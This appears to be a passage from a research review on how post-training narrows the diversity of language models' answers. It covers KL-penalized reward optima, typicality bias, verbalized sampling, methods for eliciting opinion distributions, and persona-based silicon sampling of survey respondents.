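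Some groups of people are underrepresented in the training text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that models performed poorly on African-American Vernacular English. Some models also did worse at completing factual sentences about countries with a lower GDP, probably because those countries appear less often in text. Collecting text country by country only partly fixes this. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) notes that some demographic groups within each area are still more likely to contribute.

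It is less clear how much this skew affects a base model's opinions, because the early rankings of which groups base models matched best mostly reflected how evenly each group's answers were spread across the options.

### One reference answer per request

Instruction tuning applies the same penalty to requests paired with suitable replies. Most training sets give one reference reply per request, so the penalty on that request is lowest when the model gives the reference a probability of 1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) states this result for an idealized model that can set its probabilities separately for every request. Real models carry over what they learn from one request to similar ones, so if the references on a topic take one side 60% of the time, the model can still learn something close to 60/40.

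Instruction tuning does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that tuned models could be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset, and that tuning could move diversity closer to the target in either case. Much depends on who wrote the replies in the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an unusually direct case. Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's stock story pattern, with the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

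In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity across 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The Think version learned from reasoning traces written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader set of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

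| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct version started from the tuned Think model and regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Instruct's broader data sources, though retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. Differences in training data may also explain why other studies trace the loss of diversity to different training stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found nearly the opposite for short stories. Stories by Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model,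 were 24.9% less surprising per token to an unrelated base model after instruction tuning and still 24.0% less surprising after DPO, so the whole drop came from instruction tuning.

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. The measure compares the overall meaning of whole replies, and two replies can be worded much alike while taking opposite sides, so the figure doesn't mean that Think lost 78% of its opinions. A separate test still found contradictions among Think's replies on PRISM, which could reflect either a real range of positions or incoherence.

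### The optimum of a penalized reward

In the third stage, developers train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the new probability and r(y) for the reward. Training then seeks to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from its starting point. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting probabilities and reduces the influence of the reward.

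*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. The marginal value of probability, r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1], must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

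The new odds of answer A over answer B are the old odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the starting model gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, A's reward is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The starting odds are 55/45, or about 1.22, and the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, so the new odds are about 181 to 1. The model now gives A 99.5% of the time and B 0.5%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer A. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, the trained model can still produce A almost every time, because the gap is divided by a small β and then exponentiated. The next table shows A's final share for this preference and for a much weaker one, both starting from the same 55/45 split.

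| β | 62% prefer A (gap 0.5) | 51% prefer A (gap 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| 0.25 | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98.5% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form preference collapse. In their example, 51% of raters prefer one response, and training with no KL penalty puts all the probability on it. They show that adding the penalty does not in general restore the raters' shares, even with a perfect reward model, because the starting model's probabilities still affect the result. The formula does return the Bradley-Terry shares if the starting model gives every response equal probability and β is 1. Xiao and colleagues get the same result for any starting model by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability. In their experiments with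 Llama 2 7B, this reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, which still left a large mismatch.

Some papers attribute mode collapse to the KL penalty and others to the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximization and treats the penalty as a counterweight. The formula supports this reading, since raising β always brings the model back toward its starting distribution. The penalty contributes only by preserving whatever imbalance the starting model had. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β, so reward training will not correct a starting model that strongly favors one of them.

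Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of questions about everyday decisions in which cultural values conflict, such as individualism and collectivism. Under instruction tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when the base model had leaned the other way. In some reward-training runs, the researchers flipped the preference label on 25% or 45% of the questions, leaving the trained side with only a modest majority. They report that the models' default answers shifted toward the trained side across the setups they tested.

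The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops earlier. The formula also implies no loss of diversity among answers that receive the same reward. Both points help explain the last row of the Olmo table. The models in that row were trained without a KL penalty, which in theory should produce complete collapse, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Most of their rewards were for correct mathematics, working code or following instructions, and had little to do with stories or opinions. On grade-school mathematics, where the reward did apply, the same kind of training removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version.

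### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the reward gap has represented a real difference in what people prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also create gaps between equally good answers through typicality bias, a preference for text that feels familiar. The paper connects this bias to psychological findings that people like what they have encountered before and judge statements that are easy to process to be truer and better.

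They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives a response, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

where r_true is the response's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum turns exp(r(y)/β) into exp(r_true(y)/β) × π₀(y)^(α/β). Multiplying by the starting probability gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β).

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1. Among equally good answers, training then shifts probability from the rarer ones to the more common ones. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 55/45 split between two answers becomes 60/40. With an exponent of 10, it becomes 88/12.

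Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated replies. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

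The estimates support the direction of the bias better than its size. Equally correct replies can differ in quality, and a clear, well-organized one may be both more probable and more helpful. The derivation also uses the log-probability of a whole response, while the estimates of α use the average per token. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7. For responses that are all 200 tokens long, the equivalent coefficient is 0.57/200, which gives an exponent of only about 1.03. Even an exponent this close to 1 can shift the odds between long responses considerably, because their total log-probabilities can differ by dozens of units.

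Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because it reduces random error but leaves a shared taste in place. Judges may have a similar taste. In four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This test did not control for quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training strengthens the taste in judges. In two small model families, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by as much as one percentage point during training, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points on the most unequal pairs.

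### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy in which the user prompts the model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of for one joke. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and when the prompt requests a distribution, that response contains several jokes rather than the single most typical one.

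In creative writing, the new prompt multiplied diversity by 1.6 to 2.1. The average diversity score, out of 100, rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. With the new prompt, it answered "California" five times and named 20 states. Under ordinary prompts, the diversity of Tülu 3 70B, an open model with public checkpoints, fell from 22.5 as a base model to 5.3 after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed near 15.

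Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers, whether or not the prompt also asks for their probabilities. On 40 questions with many correct answers, direct prompts covered 10% of those answers on average, prompts for a plain list covered 64%, and prompts for a list with probabilities covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as simply asking for all answers, or slightly worse.

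In one experiment, models played people whom a partner was trying to persuade to donate to charity, and the researchers compared their donations with those from 200 real conversations. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions fell from 0.39 with direct prompts to 0.29 with a list and 0.25 when the program drew each reply according to the model's stated probabilities. It fell to 0.20 when the model chose how many candidates to offer and the program picked among them at random, so the stated probabilities were not essential to the improvement. Accuracy on individual conversations barely improved, with the average error falling from $0.65 to about $0.63.

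### Neutrality, refusal and other causes

Developers also deliberately narrow some answers by training models to refuse certain requests or to stay neutral on political questions. Always declining to take sides concentrates a model's answers as much as always taking the same side. The Anthropic chat model that favored "depends on the situation" when asked about sex between unmarried adults may be an example.

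Such training does not seem to be the main cause, because concentration is common well beyond sensitive questions and does not always favor the neutral option. In 600 simulated rolls of a die, Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a four 297 times and never rolled a one. Neither dice rolls nor the names of states call for neutrality. On a political question, text-davinci-003's near-total approval of Joe Biden was not neutral either.

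Typicality bias predicts concentration on harmless questions, but it can only strengthen what the starting model already favored. It cannot explain why the models that Dierking and colleagues trained moved to the side their base versions had opposed. The content of the training signal caused that shift. The two Olmo versions were trained with similar methods on different data and lost their diversity at different stages, which suggests that narrow reference answers are a further cause.

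Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity. When they made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell on many tasks but diversity barely changed, so the narrowing was in what the models had learned. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes to the concentration of answers on opinion questions. That would require training the same base model several times, changing one cause at a time, and comparing each resulting model's answers with human answers.

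### Losing the habit and losing the knowledge

All of these causes change which answers a model gives. A model's answers can become less varied while it remains able to predict how people's answers vary. A judge's choice of winner reflects the answer it tends to give, whereas SimBench tests that predictive ability by requesting percentages, which is why tuning could raise scores there.

For the question about US states, Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to list all possible answers with probabilities, then compared these with how often each answer appears in a large collection of web text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the text was 0.14 with this method and 0.54 when answers were drawn one at a time. On this question, the tuned model could still describe a distribution that it no longer produced. But that was the distribution of web text, which may be far from the distribution of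 opinion on contested questions.

Strong training can also damage a model's knowledge of the opposing value. Dierking and colleagues told their one-sided models to answer according to that value, and the models became steadily worse at this as training continued. To find out why, the researchers showed the models two answers and asked which one expressed the value. Models that failed to follow the instruction usually also failed to recognize the right answer, and only a small share of the failures looked like refusal. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with further training.

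A small amount of training on recognition questions reversed the loss in Llama 3.1, raising both recognition and instruction-following from near zero to over 90%. The model largely kept its one-sided default. The recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

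## Token probabilities, sampled answers and verbalized distributions

Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a model by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking the model to write out percentages. The spread they find depends on the method, because a tuned model can sometimes describe a distribution of answers that it no longer produces.

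### What each method costs

Reading token probabilities takes a single run of the model and involves no sampling error, but it is possible only if the developer gives users access to the probabilities. Anthropic did not when Meister and colleagues tested its models in 2024, and many other companies return probabilities for only the most probable tokens. The method also takes more runs when answers are longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airports, identified by three-letter codes, would take 300 to 900 runs.

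Counting sampled answers works with any model and lets the model reason first or reply in its own words, but precise estimates require many calls. With 20 calls, a 50% share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and an answer with a true probability of 1% has an 82% chance of never appearing. If the model replies with a single letter at the standard randomness setting, the counts approach the token probabilities as the number of calls grows, so sampling takes more calls than reading the probabilities and shows the same concentration of answers.

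Meister and colleagues sampled with fewer calls by having the model write 30 answers in one reply, as a string of letters starting with, for example, ABBBAABD. These answers are not independent draws, because the model can balance later letters against those it has already written, which it cannot do across separate calls.

A verbalized distribution takes one call and no access to token probabilities. When models named one travel destination per call, they almost always gave the same few, but in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* a single call for percentages produced 34 or 35 destinations. The method does require the model to follow the format, and in 2024 Llama 3 8B wrote usable percentages only 40% of the time. Llama 2 70B did so 97% of the time but produced a usable sequence of 30 answers only 3% of the time. A less visible weakness is that the percentages need not match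 how the model would answer the question itself.

### A coin with a known bias

Meister and colleagues compared the three methods on a task that requires no knowledge of people. They told GPT-4 the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. GPT-4 came close to the stated bias both when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips and when it gave a percentage.

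*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* repeated this kind of test on GPT-4o with 200 separate calls for each target. When the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. The model therefore used the instruction only to work out which answer was more likely. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for single answers and about 0.03 for both lists of 20 answers and stated percentages.

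The model only had to copy the percentages from the prompt, so their accuracy isn't very impressive. Producing a sequence with the right share of heads requires somewhat more. The coin test mainly shows that token probabilities can be badly wrong even when the prompt contains the correct distribution. Concentrated token probabilities on a survey question therefore don't prove that the model lacks information about how people's opinions divide.

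Instructions to reason barely improved the single answers. One version told GPT-4o to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer, which would work if the number were random. The average distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't solve the problem either. At temperature T, an answer with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T), which divides the logarithm of the odds between two answers (the log-odds) by T. A 70/30 split has log-odds of 0.85. GPT-4o's log-odds for that target were 14.75, so matching it would require a temperature of about 17. The highest setting available to users is 2, at which the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1.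 Adding the target distribution to the prompt had worsened the mismatch by raising the log-odds from 6.50 to 14.75.

Because the model fails at drawing single answers, an outside program can draw them from the model's stated percentages, as in the charity-donation experiment. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models that describe distributions much better than they sample them. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains the model to draw answers in the stated proportions. On opinion questions, the trained model's draws were 0.14 to 0.32 closer to the target in total variation distance than those of the best prompting method. The prompts gave the target probability of every option to three decimals, so the training improved sampling without adding knowledge of opinion.

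### The 2024 benchmark

For their main comparison, Meister and colleagues used human opinions from three sources. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people, and 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries differ strongly. They also ran a new survey of 346 people, covering 235 books picked by *The New York Times*. Each person read summaries of 26 books and rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read each one.

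The researchers steered five models toward each group in two ways. For persona steering, they told the model to answer as the group. For few-shot steering, they also gave it the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions. The next table gives the total variation distance from people's answers, averaged over both kinds of steering and all three sources. The last column gives the knowledge-to-simulation gap, the paper's term for the percentage by which the error grows when the model writes a sequence of answers instead of percentages.

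| Model | Verbalized | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| Uniform guess | 0.363 | | | |

Every model did best when it stated percentages, and every set of token probabilities was worse than a uniform guess. GPT-4 ranked second of the five models scored on percentages but last of the three scored on token probabilities. A researcher who used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 understood group opinion less well than GPT-3.5.

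Adjusting the temperature after the fact reduced GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296. However, the researchers chose the temperature that best fit the human answers, which is impossible for a question without human data. The results for Llama 3 are also hard to explain. On GlobalOpinionQA with persona steering, the model's distance rose from 0.462 to 0.546 after the adjustment, although a temperature of 1 would have left it at 0.462.

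GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because its percentages were poor; they were less accurate than GPT-4's sequences. Part of the gap may come from sampling error, which averages 0.115 even for 30 perfect draws. If that error and GPT-4's error of 0.229 are independent, they combine to about 0.256, which would account for roughly half of the 21% gap. Sampling error probably contributes less than this, because a model that balances its sequence makes less random error than a fair draw would.

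The averages hide large differences between the three sources:

| Model and method | Steering | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, verbalized | persona | 0.181 | 0.319 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4, verbalized | few-shot | 0.179 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus, verbalized | persona | 0.238 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Claude Opus, verbalized | few-shot | 0.146 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | persona | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.682 |
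| GPT-4, token probabilities | few-shot | 0.491 | 0.461 | 0.650 |
| Uniform guess | none | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |

On OpinionQA, naming the group helped a lot. When the group wasn't named, GPT-4's percentages differed from people's answers by 0.400, slightly worse than a uniform guess. On the books, naming the group made all five models' percentages worse, and GPT-4 with persona steering did worse than a uniform guess.

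One reason was that the models stereotyped Democrats as keen readers. Averaged over the five models, 13% of simulated Democrats said they were very unlikely to read a given book and 25% very likely, while the real figures were 33% and 12%. The models came much closer to the real figures when given real distributions from similar books. People who guessed how Democrats would answer made the same mistake to a smaller degree.

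The book survey is also a noisy reference. Each group gave about 18 ratings per book, and a sample that small would typically be about 0.15 from the opinions of the wider population. Even a perfect forecast of the population's opinions would therefore score about 0.15, not far below the 0.223 for a uniform guess. The models' failure to beat the uniform guess on books is thus weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears. The noise can't explain why persona steering made the percentages worse, since they were compared with the same ratings with and without steering.

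Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to estimate how each group had answered the OpinionQA and book questions. The workers' estimates were on average 0.250 from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's percentages, 0.219 for Claude Opus's and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. The researchers don't regard this as a success for the models, because people are known to be poor at predicting what members of the other party think. Workers who estimated their own group's answers were not significantly more accurate than outsiders.

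### How the comparison has held up

Later studies mostly confirm that asking a model for percentages matches human opinion more closely than sampling its answers. On 100 OpinionQA questions, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared asking GPT-4o once for percentages with asking it 100 times to answer, each time as a different person. The distance from the public's answers was 0.22 for the percentages and 0.46 for the counted replies. Replacing the 100 generic descriptions with descriptions of people who had answered each question in the real survey did not reduce the distance, which was 0.48.

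The advantage of percentages over counted replies doesn't seem limited to questions the model knows well. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were least accurate, they were still closer to people's answers than the counted replies were, with a distance of 0.339 against 0.494.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models also did better when asked for percentages than when their answers were sampled, but that the reverse held for models trained on records of human behavior. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for percentages. The advantage of percentages therefore comes from how developers train chat models, and different training can remove it.

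Liu and colleagues reran the three parts of the 2024 benchmark on six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The percentages the models stated were again somewhat too flat, and their token probabilities were again far too concentrated. With persona steering, the stated percentages had an average distance of 0.288 from people's answers. This was no better than GPT-4's result in 2024, though three of the six newer models were open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters.

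Asking for percentages had an advantage over token probabilities in the shape of the distribution, but almost none in identifying the most popular answer. On World Values Survey questions, Liu and colleagues scored each method's top answer by how close it was on the scale to the most popular human answer. Three models scored 0.80, 0.81 and 0.75 with token probabilities and 0.81, 0.79 and 0.77 with percentages.

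### Predicting American polls

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested forecasts of political opinion on a larger scale, using 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The study divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (two) and race (white and non-white), which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, GPT-4o-mini either stated a predicted distribution of the group's answers in a single call or answered 20 times as a random member of the group, giving a one-sentence reason each time.

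The stated distribution was closer to people's answers than the repeated answers were in 77% of the combinations, and its normalized Wasserstein distance was 0.107 lower on average. Most of the difference came from spread. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was 0.042 too high on average, while that of the repeated answers was 0.423 too low, and in many cases all 20 answers were identical. Repeated answers did better in some cases where the human group was nearly unanimous, because the stated distributions still gave too much weight to the other options.

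The average Wasserstein distance of 0.090 for stated distributions isn't comparable with figures from other studies. The paper also reports an average difference of 0.147 between the model's mean answers and people's. On a common scale, a Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference in means, so the two figures must use different scales.

Errors were larger for conservatives. With the question held constant, the difference in mean answers was higher than for moderates by 0.065 for very conservative groups, 0.046 for conservative groups, 0.008 for liberal groups and 0.013 for very liberal groups. Errors varied little by race or gender, although two categories for each are too few to show much. Asking for a reason first improved the overall fit very slightly. A reminder that opinion need not follow a bell curve didn't improve the fit and made the mean answers slightly less accurate.

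There is only weak evidence about which issues are easiest to predict. Gong and colleagues studied this indirectly, without tabulating errors by issue. They turned each question's text into 100 numbers that represent its meaning, used a regression to predict the error from those numbers, and then checked which topics were related to which numbers. From this they suggest that the model did better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender. The method can easily mislead because a topic is related to many of the numbers. For example, one number strongly related to federal spending predicts larger errors, and another predicts smaller ones.

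The errors in stated distributions were partly predictable. On questions held out of the regression, the group and the question's wording explained about half the variation in the Wasserstein distance. For repeated answers, the same approach did worse than predicting the average error. A pollster could therefore estimate in advance where the stated percentages are least reliable and survey people there. Gong and colleagues tested only one small model, and the relationship may differ for others.

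### A forecast of other people's answers

Meister and colleagues asked models for the distribution of answers from a named group, as Hu and colleagues did in SimBench. The percentages are therefore estimates of how that group would answer. Even accurate estimates do not show which answer the model would choose, just as a pollster can correctly report 60% support for a policy that she opposes.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the top answer in a model's verbalized percentages differed from the top answer in its token probabilities. The two differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions, even when they told three models to answer as a typical respondent from a given country. On the three parts of the 2024 benchmark, the top answers matched 71.6% of the time across six models.

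Their remedy is a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen so that the model's own top answer usually still ranks first. This raised agreement from 71.6% to 95.6%, but also raised the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The average therefore makes sense for describing how a model will behave when it plays a member of the group, but it gives a worse estimate of what people think.

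A model judge whose token probabilities for two responses are 99% and 1% will produce the same hard label almost every time, even if it could accurately forecast that people would split 60/40. To record that split, the developer has to ask the judge instead what share of a stated population would prefer each response, and store the answer as a soft label.

### Recall or inference

A model might forecast a poll correctly because its training data included the results. Pew and the World Values Survey publish their findings, and news articles repeat them. The Cooperative Election Study that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data contained results for their exact groups, but they can't rule out that it contained summaries of the survey. If recall explains much of the accuracy, the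 model will not be as accurate on questions that nobody has polled.

The 2024 book survey was new, so no model could have read its results, and the models barely beat a uniform guess on it. This would happen if their larger advantage elsewhere came from recalling published results. It would also happen if the human reference data were noisy and people's answers had little to do with their group, so the comparison can't show whether the models relied on recall.

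Researchers have tried several other checks for memorization. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) argues that a model that had memorized a survey would give nearly exact figures for each country. This argument addresses word-for-word memorization, but not the possibility that a model absorbed from news coverage that support is high in one country and low in another. The study also tested whether the predictions changed when information in the prompt was removed or altered. Its data allow a stronger comparison between models, because the survey appeared in early 2024, after the training data ended for one of the four models but before it ended for the other three.

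*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o predicted published experiments from 2024, after its training data ended, more accurately than those from any other year. This suggests that recall is not the main explanation for its accuracy, although drafts often circulate before publication and could have been in the training data. Predicting the conclusions of experiments is also a different task from predicting how opinion divides.

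Annual surveys allow a further check. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses reports on computer security staff from 2017 to 2025 and compares each model's accuracy for the years before and after its training data ends. A drop in accuracy after that point would suggest that the model was recalling the earlier results. The comparison can also reveal a model that gives much the same answer for every year, which would look accurate whenever opinion did not change.

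The safest approach is to record forecasts before anyone has answered the survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* did this with simulated respondents and new questions. The simulations could rank the questions, which memory cannot explain. However, the researchers conclude that average answers, variances and the size of group differences still have to come from people. Reconstructing an opinion distribution requires these quantities, so the result is evidence that models can make some inferences, but not that they can accurately forecast spread.

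A test combining these designs could separate the two explanations. Researchers would write new questions on subjects that polls already cover, so that a model wouldn't fail simply for not knowing about recent events. They would record the model's percentages, then put the new and old questions to the same sample of people. Some of the new questions would change a detail that should affect the answers. For example, if a published poll found 60% support for a minimum wage of $15 an hour, a new question might propose $25. A model that relies on recall would stay near 60%, while one that infers opinion from what it knows about people should give a lower figure, and the survey would show how much lower it should be. The difference in error between the old and new questions would estimate how much recall contributes.

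Even a good result would leave some doubt about preference labels. Usually no published poll covers a given pair of chatbot responses, or anything closely related, so a judge must predict how people would divide over the pair almost entirely by inference.

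## Answering as a described person or group

Researchers can also use silicon sampling, in which they have a model answer as one described person, or persona, at a time and count the answers. If personas disagreed wherever the people they represent disagree, one model could reproduce the spread of human opinion that its own answers lack.

### From traits to totals

Researchers start with a survey of real people. For each respondent, they write a prompt that lists the person's recorded traits, such as age, race, education, income and party, and tells the model to answer as that person. They then ask the model the survey question and record one answer. If the description also draws on an interview or the person's earlier answers, they usually call the persona a digital twin.

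The estimate for a population, or for any group within it, is the share of its personas that chose each option. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) writes the share choosing option x as

S(x) = (1/N) Σ 1{xⱼ = x},

where N is the number of personas, xⱼ is the answer persona j chose, and the term in the sum is 1 if that answer is x and 0 otherwise. In the paper's main method, each persona instead states a percentage for every option, and the researchers average the percentages. A persona that leans 65/35 toward "yes" then adds 0.65 to "yes" and 0.35 to "no." If it has to choose, it adds a whole vote to one side.

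Taking the traits from a representative survey corrects one fault of the training text. The share of a population that gives an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | traits) × P(traits),

summed over every combination of traits. A model with no persona in its prompt may give too much weight to the kinds of people who write the most. The survey supplies the correct weights, so the model only has to know how people with given traits answer. Correct weights can't repair mistakes in that knowledge.

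### Errors between groups and errors within them

Suppose a city has equal numbers of renters and homeowners, and a survey asks whether the city should allow more apartment buildings. The table compares people's answers with those of two imaginary sets of personas.

| | Renters saying yes | Owners saying yes | Everyone saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Personas that exaggerate the difference | 95% | 5% | 50% |
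| Personas that erase the difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both sets of personas match the total exactly. The exaggerating set triples the gap between renters and owners, from 30 points to 90, which is an error between groups. It also makes renters nearly unanimous, although a third of real renters disagree with the rest, which is an error within a group. The other set removes the gap and makes each group somewhat more divided than it is.

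The variance of the answers divides into the same two parts, the variance of the group averages and the average variance within the groups. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the people in the table have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.0225 is between the groups and 0.2275 is within them. The exaggerating personas also have a total variance of 0.25, but 0.2025 is between the groups and 0.0475 is within them. On a yes-or-no question, the overall share of "yes" answers determines the total variance, so if that share is right, exaggerating the differences between groups reduces disagreement within them.

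On a scale with more than two answers, personas can match the average human answer without reproducing the spread of opinion. If renters average 3.5 on a five-point scale, equally many owners average 2.5, and every persona answers 3, the overall average is right, but the personas show no disagreement between or within the two groups.

A single tendency could produce several of these errors. Suppose a model always gives the most common answer among people who share the persona's traits. On the apartment question, every renter persona would say yes and every owner persona would say no, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. On another question, where 65% of renters and 55% of owners say yes, every persona would say yes, which erases the difference and makes both majorities unanimous.

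*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives a similar explanation of models' behavior, that they stick much more closely than real people do to the answers expected of someone with a given profile. Better knowledge of group opinion would not fix this, because a model that knew exactly how renters' opinions divide would still leave out the minority view if it gave its best guess for each renter.

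### Election-study respondents, real and simulated

Argyle and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term silicon sampling, make the optimistic case. They wrote first-person backstories for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of U.S. voters. Each backstory used up to ten traits, including party, ideology, race and church attendance. They then measured the probability that GPT-3, a base model, would complete a sentence about the person's vote with the name of each major candidate.

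The simulated Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with the 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% that respondents reported. Argyle and colleagues also turned each persona's probability into a single vote and compared it with the real person's vote. The tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous leaning underlies each vote, was between 0.90 and 0.94. It was highest in 2020, and that election took place after GPT-3's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the result.

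In another test, they presented a respondent's answers to 11 survey questions as a mock interview and had GPT-3 answer a twelfth. The strength of the association between pairs of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.026 on average between GPT-3's answers and the human ones. They concluded that a single model contains many distinct patterns of opinion and that a suitable backstory can select one.

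Votes suit this method because most people who identify with a party vote for its candidate. The backstory is almost enough to predict the vote, and there is little disagreement within each group for the model to reproduce. The match was poor for independents who leaned toward neither party, whose votes the backstory does not reveal. The test shows that GPT-3 could connect traits with votes, but not that it could reproduce the spread of opinion on an issue that divides members of the same party.

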